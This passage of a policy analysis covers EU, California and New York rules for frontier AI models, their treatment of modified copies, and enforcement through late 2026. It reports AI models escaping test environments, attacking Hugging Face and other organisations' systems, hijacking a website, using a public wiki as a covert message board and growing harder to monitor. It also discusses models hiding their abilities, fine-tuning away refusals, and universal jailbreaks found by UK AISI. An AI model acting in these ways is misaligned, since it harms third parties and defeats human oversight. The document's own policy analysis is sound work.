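| Development | Writes a safety framework with measurable tiers of risk; runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute |
| Before release | Assesses the model fully; brings in outside evaluators; decides whether the risks are acceptable; sends the AI Office a report on the model |
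| After release | Monitors use; gives outside evaluators access; updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months; reports serious incidents |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks its model might create.

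The chapter's instructions for testing account for the possibility that safeguards will fail. Evaluators should have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as one without refusal training, and should try as hard to draw out its abilities as a realistic attacker would. They should also consider that the model may conceal its abilities. Separately, the company tests how easily someone could get around or disable its safeguards, which should withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Biden's order had not expressly required either kind of test.

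A signatory may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety for what its tests may have missed. If the risks are not acceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by strengthening its safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. This makes release depend on the assessment, which Article 55 does not do.

The company still sets its own risk thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments. But a regulator now receives the full framework and the model report, and can challenge thresholds as vague as those Stelling and colleagues criticised.

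Some of the chapter's exceptions favour the company. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In some circumstances it can deliver the full report up to 15 working days after release, with an interim report in the meantime. It may also send the report on the day it releases the model, which leaves the AI Office no time to read it first and means that any objection to an open-weight model would come too late.

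The deadlines for reporting incidents are tighter. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It can complete the report later.

### Who signed the Code, and who refused

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and two of the European developers at the centre of the 2023 dispute, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The leading Chinese developers had not signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

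Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second objection has some merit. Recital 114, for example, mentions external testing only "as appropriate", whereas the Code makes it the normal practice for the most capable models. But a company that finds the Code too demanding can comply with the Act in another way, so it is hard to see the Code as an illegal extension of the law.

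A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, it must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". Euronews (2025) reported that companies that did not sign could face more scrutiny. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not fully complied in the first year as acting in good faith. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

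### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is one third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

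Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, shows how high this bar is. The compute needed to train such a model is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

- Original training: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.
- One third of that: about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or training on 5.2 trillion tokens.
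- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 405 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations.

Ten million tokens is a generous estimate of what it takes to train a model to stop refusing requests, and training on that many would use about one five-hundred-thousandth of the compute that makes someone a provider. Only a well-funded AI developer could reach that threshold.

The Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary firms could adapt models without taking on a frontier developer's paperwork. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. That is sensible for a hospital that trains a model on its own terminology. But the threshold is based on how much computing a modification takes, and a modification that takes little computing can be more dangerous than one that takes more.

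Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer, which must consider before release how others might remove its safeguards. After publishing the weights, the developer can do little about a modified copy, and the person who made that copy has no duties under Article 55. California's SB 1047 treated modified models differently.

These guidelines are not binding. They show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and it could choose a test based on how dangerous a change is.

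### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen lists them by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission can demand information and documents, access and evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A recall would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Before taking such measures, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

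The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect a few days before these powers did, did not change the four duties of Article 55. Its delays apply to the Act's older rules on uses of AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The original law's transitional period for frontier models still applies, giving providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

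Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July. Pour Demain, a policy organisation that favours strict enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Enforcement also began during the crisis over models escaping from test environments. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had also got into the systems of three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more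 actively.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also wanted to know how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

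In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen points out that a Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires companies to report without undue delay and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September the same spokesman told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model.

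The Commission has so far acted more cautiously than that language suggests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that by mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In November it asked for further details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

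In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also argued that the EU needs the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on companies' own declarations. An office with 36 evaluators can check only some of these claims.

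*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. By then it had not announced a fine or removed a frontier model from the market.

Both incidents happened during tests, which creates a legal difficulty for any investigation. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act imposes no duties for a model still being tested, however much damage the model does.

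The European Commission can reasonably argue that Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. If a company later releases the model, the tests before release are part of what the Act requires, and a test that let the model attack someone else is evidence of how well the company assessed the risk. Internal use may also count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can do this by building the model into its own system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

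The exclusion would be much harder to overcome for an experimental model that a company never released or put to use. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the EU could act on an escape only if it could link the incident to a model that had reached the market.

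## California's SB 1047 and unsafe changes after training

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including any that other people caused with modified copies of the models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

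SB 1047 dealt more directly with what happens to a model after training than any other instrument of 2023 or 2024. California and New York have since passed laws that keep many of the bill's documentation and reporting requirements but drop the developer's responsibility for modified copies.

### What the bill covered

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to any "covered model". Until 2027 that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would only rise with inflation.

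Coverage under SB 1047 therefore depended on a model's size and cost, whereas Executive Order 14110's definition depended on dangerous abilities. Danger mattered under SB 1047 only once a model was covered, which avoided arguments about whether the bill applied but left out every cheap model.

The bill also applied to a "covered model derivative", which could be any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
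- a copy that someone had modified in some way other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, subject to an oddly worded clause about cost;
- a copy combined with other software.

SB 1047 defined a "post-training modification" as any change, by any means, to what a model could do. Its examples were fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, integrating it into other software, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". Training an open-weight model to stop refusing requests would have counted.

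Developers had to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

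SB 1047 would not have held a developer responsible for a disaster that relied on information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for one that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

### What a developer had to do

Section 22603 set out developers' duties, several of which began before training. Developers would have needed reasonable security against theft, misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications" of the model and any derivatives they controlled, including protection against sophisticated attackers. This would have helped prevent a hacker or disloyal employee from tampering with the developer's own copies, but it did not apply to copies the developer had given away.

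The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and follow it. The protocol had to describe tests for whether the model, or its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to explain in detail how those tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, so testing only the finished model would not have been enough. The explanation also had to cover how the tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to modify other models or create new ones.

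Under SB 1047, a developer could take safeguards such as refusal training and filters into account in its tests "as appropriate", but it also had to consider what the model could do once somebody had removed them. The bill thus combined the approaches of the Seoul commitments and Executive Order 14110.

Before training, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the covered model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not have to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, which for an open-weight model could be nearly all of them.

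Before releasing the model, or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to:

1. assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm;
2. record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
3. take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, for derivatives as well as the original;
4. take reasonable care to make the actions of the model and its derivatives traceable to them.

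Section 22603(c) prohibited the use or release of a model or derivative "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Of the earlier instruments, only the Seoul commitments had a comparable rule, which nobody could enforce.

The bill did not require a licence. The developer first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, and had up to 30 days after release to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue and ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. That might have worked well enough for a hosted model, but a court order a month after open weights were released would have come too late.

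The bill allowed financial penalties mainly when a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. It capped them at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. For any model that met the $100 million test, those caps were at least $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. From 2026 developers would have needed an independent audit every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

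### From excluding danger to taking care

The legislature relaxed the bill's central standard twice in seven months, each time changing how much a developer had to know about other people's modifications to its model.

| Version | What the developer had to show | When fine-tuning made a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | It could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or else it took on further duties | Never |
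| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability, or else further duties | Above 25 per cent of the original training compute |
| 18 June, committee proposal | Reasonable assurance, with no exemption from the duties | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Late August, final | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risk | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

The California Legislature's 8 April 2024 version of SB 1047 required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The finding had to allow for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

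A group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that this requirement was circular, because a developer had to test a model to know that it was safe but could not train the model until it knew. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explained that they had misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine whether it *could* make the finding. The committee expected that most developers could not, but they could still train their models under stricter precautions. Even so, it was awkward to require developers to begin by making a judgement about a model that did not yet exist.

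The California Legislature's version of 5 June made the determination optional and replaced "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Two weeks later an Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to plan and test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also identified a weakness in the rule on release, which then required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee feared that this only required developers to try not to release such a model, and replaced it with a prohibition.

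The last big change came in August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many amendments that Anthropic had suggested in a letter offering support if the legislature changed the bill. The amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, which Mowshowitz, in his favourable but detailed *Guide to SB 1047*, describes as a relaxation. They also removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the penalty of perjury for false certifications.

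A developer may be unable to give "assurance" about a model, however hard it tries, because it cannot know everything that strangers will do with the weights. "Care" depends instead on the developer's own conduct. To judge it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Weak protocols look more reasonable when every developer has one, but the bill stated that none of these factors was conclusive.

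The shutdown duty narrowed in the same period. The April text covered all copies in the possession of "a person", which could have included anyone who had downloaded the model. The June committee amendments limited the duty for derivative models to those the developer controlled, and the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The August text extended this limit to the covered model itself.

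### When responsibility passed to the modifier

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties of section 22603. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill. The original developer's duty of care continued to cover the modified copy.

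The compute figure is nearly a third of the 10^26 operations that made a model covered, and the EU later chose one third as its cutoff. The Assembly privacy committee said it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI guidance suggesting that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000. If these rough figures are right, a customer could alter the model with about one sixty-five-millionth of the original training data.

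The committee nevertheless kept the threshold and let a state body revise it starting in 2027. This left the original developer responsible for the cheap changes most likely to strip out safeguards, and for some very expensive changes over which it had no say.

The August amendments added the cost test and, in doing so, appear to have introduced a drafting error. Fine-tuning creates a new covered model only if it costs more than $10 million. The definition of a derivative repeats this wording, so a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". One would expect the definition to cover fine-tuning that costs less. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, has the same wording as the official text.

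A literal reading of the clause leaves out the kind of modification that worried the bill's drafters. Suppose somebody spends $5,000 fine-tuning a covered model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tuning cost too little for the result to count as a new covered model or as a derivative under the fine-tuning clause. The clause on other modifications does not apply either, because it covers only those "unrelated to fine-tuning". The copy might still qualify as a derivative if somebody combined it with other software.

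The literal reading becomes stranger as computing gets cheaper:

- The main threshold implies a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, or $1 for every 10^18.
- At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so a modifier could spend more than $10 million without exceeding the compute limit.
- At a third of that price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million. No fine-tuned copy could then stay within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million, so the clause would cover nothing.

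Mowshowitz expected prices to fall that far by January 2027. The legislature probably did not intend a definition that would cover nothing within two and a half years. The June version had no cost test and covered every fine-tuned copy below the compute limit, and the supporters' guides treated cheap fine-tuning as the original developer's responsibility. A court could also have read "not exceeding" as applying to the compute and the cost together. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally, so they would probably have read the clause as the legislature intended, but a company facing a penalty of tens of millions of dollars would certainly have argued for the literal reading.

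Even if the clause had been repaired, falling prices would have caused another problem. At 10 cents per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^26 operations, the minimum for an original covered model. An outsider could then have done that much further training, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result if its lack of care had materially enabled a disaster. The state agency could not have fixed this because it had no power to change the dollar amounts.

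### The dispute over other people's changes

The bill's opponents argued mainly that a developer cannot control what others do with a model. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm. It thought it unfair to hold a developer liable who "could not foresee, let alone block, any and all conceivable uses". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm and many inconceivable ones, whether from the model itself or from third parties using it, an exercise it described as "speculative fiction".

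Others made the point about open weights. Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would expose companies to so much liability that they would stop releasing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open ones. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, partly because it would hold original developers responsible for later misuse. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls their intervention in a state bill unusual. One of the eight, Scott Peters, later co-sponsored the federal FRONTIER Act.

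OpenAI opposed the bill on other grounds, arguing in a letter of 21 August that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models and that a separate Californian regime might drive engineers and companies out of the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision in the letter.

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, also supported it. The Senate committee quotes Hinton calling the bill "a very sensible approach" and Bengio calling it practical. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted it to be stricter. Its letter asked the legislature to require outside audits and remove the $500 million damage threshold. The legislature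 added the audits but kept the threshold. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies told Newsom that their companies could feasibly test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

Recording Law's guide to state law, *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The company was more hesitant, writing to Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that it was not certain.

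Supporters answered the argument about control by pointing to the new standard, which required developers to take reasonable care but not to foresee every use or prevent every harm. The *Section-By-Section Summary* notes that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care of everybody. Most developers of open models would also never have spent $100 million training one. University researchers and startups that fine-tuned somebody else's model for less than $10 million had no duties under the bill, so fears for "budding" programmers were misplaced, at least as far as direct duties went.

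The bill regulated the decision to publish a model's weights, which the developer controls, though opponents were right that the developer cannot control the weights after that. Developers can also foresee that people will remove safeguards, since somebody had put out an uncensored version of a Llama 2 variant within a day. If a developer's tests showed that a cheaply modified copy could help someone kill thousands of people, reasonable care would probably have meant keeping the weights private.

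A fairer complaint was that nobody knew how much testing would satisfy a court. There was little evidence in 2024 on whether any safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, so a cautious company's lawyers might have advised against releasing models that were in fact harmless. The exclusion for harms that the developer had not "materially enabled" would have given developers limited reassurance, since publishing the weights arguably enables everything that people later do with them. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access, so developers could not have transferred the legal risk through a licence forbidding dangerous uses.

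Small companies also had an indirect interest. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, firms that built on them would have been worse off, even if the bill did not apply to them. Supporters could reasonably reply that Meta would withhold only models whose risks a careful developer could not rule out. The two sides therefore disagreed about how often a large open model would be dangerous, and about who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty.

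### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected to which models the bill covered and to the evidence behind it. He did not rely on the argument about open weights. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that developers should adopt safety protocols.

He argued first that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Under the bill's text, a cheap model that designed pathogens would indeed have been exempt, and no regulation could have changed that, because the $100 million minimum was fixed. The Chamber of Commerce had made the same criticism in the spring. The criticism is a better reason to add rules for specialised models than to have none for large ones.

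Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The bill's duties did apply to a model regardless of its use, but the tests, the safeguards and the ban all concerned critical harm, so a chatbot's recipe suggestions would have needed no special treatment. Rules based on where a system is used would also do little to stop someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards to plan an attack.

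His remaining objection was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and that regulation needed to adapt. Evidence was indeed lacking, and the Assembly committee had conceded that models above 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". But the bill could adapt through annual updates to the compute thresholds and annual reviews of each company's protocol. Only the dollar amounts were fixed, and the legislature had included them partly to reassure the small companies that opposed the bill.

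A year later Newsom signed a law that also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, points out that the new law, like SB 1047, regulates developers rather than the businesses that deploy AI. Newsom's third objection therefore explains the difference between the two bills better than his complaints about model size and context do, because the new law was designed mainly to produce evidence.

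### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to recommend a policy. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, an approach it called "trust but verify". Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, to follow these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

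New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule close to SB 1047's. It also covered some models derived from larger ones (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

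| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety document | Protocol with prescribed contents, under a duty of reasonable care | Framework that the company writes, publishes and must follow | Published framework |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general ban | Ban removed before the law took effect |
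| Other people's modified copies | Within the original developer's duty of care | No equivalent duty | No equivalent duty |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

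Both laws require the safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) matches the federal FRONTIER Act on these numbers.

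SB 53 covers some changes made after training. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, and its framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. The compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning. But SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's requirement to explain how tests account for outsiders changing the model, or of its duty of care over the modified copies those outsiders produce. A developer may include those subjects in its framework and would then have to follow what it wrote.

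SB 53 also lets each company choose the level of risk at which it will withhold a model, which is the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. A company's framework must describe how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. California can fine a company that releases a model it had promised in writing to withhold, but a company that makes no such promise faces no such fine.

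Winshell attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. The late changes listed in an Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis fit that account. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and another made assessments confidential if they covered models that companies use only internally. Anthropic supported SB 53 without the hesitation it had shown over SB 1047.

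There is also a case on the merits for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The uncertainty over SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold is a fair example. But the bill would have largely let developers choose their own tests and safeguards and required outsiders to check the work, so it was less prescriptive than the contrast with disclosure suggests.

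### Enforcement by late 2026

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Pho, California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury. This condition came from a late amendment, which the Assembly's list describes as limiting certain kinds of reportable incident to those "that actually result in harm".

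SB 1047 had a wider definition, which covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because, for example, a covered model acted on its own "other than at the request of a user". People could have argued over whether the Hugging Face attack raised that risk enough, but OpenAI would have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The governor's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reports that SB 53 also did not cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. It adds that SB 53 does not require the independent auditors that SB 1047 would have. An auditor might not have prevented any of these incidents, but could have checked beforehand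 whether the companies were following their own rules for containing models during testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

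Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance and deception are long-established legal claims that do not need an AI statute. This partly supports the argument, common among SB 1047's critics, that general law already applies to careless developers. But the lawsuit came only after OpenAI's models had broken into other people's systems, and a court has yet to decide whether the claims succeed.

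New York's law has no enforcement record because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state's new AI office made its first full-time hire only in September, when Hochul suggested that New York could also require an AI "kill switch". Large developers have been able to register since 10 November. A week later the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York's definition of loss of control also requires death or injury, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack might not be reportable there either. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

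*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy, but it also urges California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers have inside knowledge of the law, though not all of them are disinterested, since one now works at the state office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic.

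California legislators introduced several stronger bills on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them and, in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. The author of AB 1 is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it amended SB 1047. SB 27 would go further and could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, while SB 11 would impose a moratorium. Lawmakers also want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face disclosure.

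## Whether safeguards hold after a model is released

All the instruments of 2023 and 2024 share the premise that safeguards can fail once people are using a model. When Anderljung and colleagues set out that premise in a July 2023 white paper, they had examples of failure but few systematic measurements. Government institutes have since spent about three years testing frontier models, partly by attacking the models' safeguards. The results support the premise much more strongly for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a determined developer can now make attacks on a hosted model far slower and more expensive.

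### Hosted models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, works with leading companies to test their safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested. The jailbroken models gave answers almost as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards.

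However, each success had come to require much more effort. UK AISI compared tests of two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed only 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute links the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and repair weaknesses quickly.

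Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, so these results make the safeguards as a whole look stronger than they are. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said in a talk that one model's safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Protection against terrorism is also weak. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing an attack. A company can therefore truthfully claim that its safeguards resist experts for hours even if most subjects are poorly protected.

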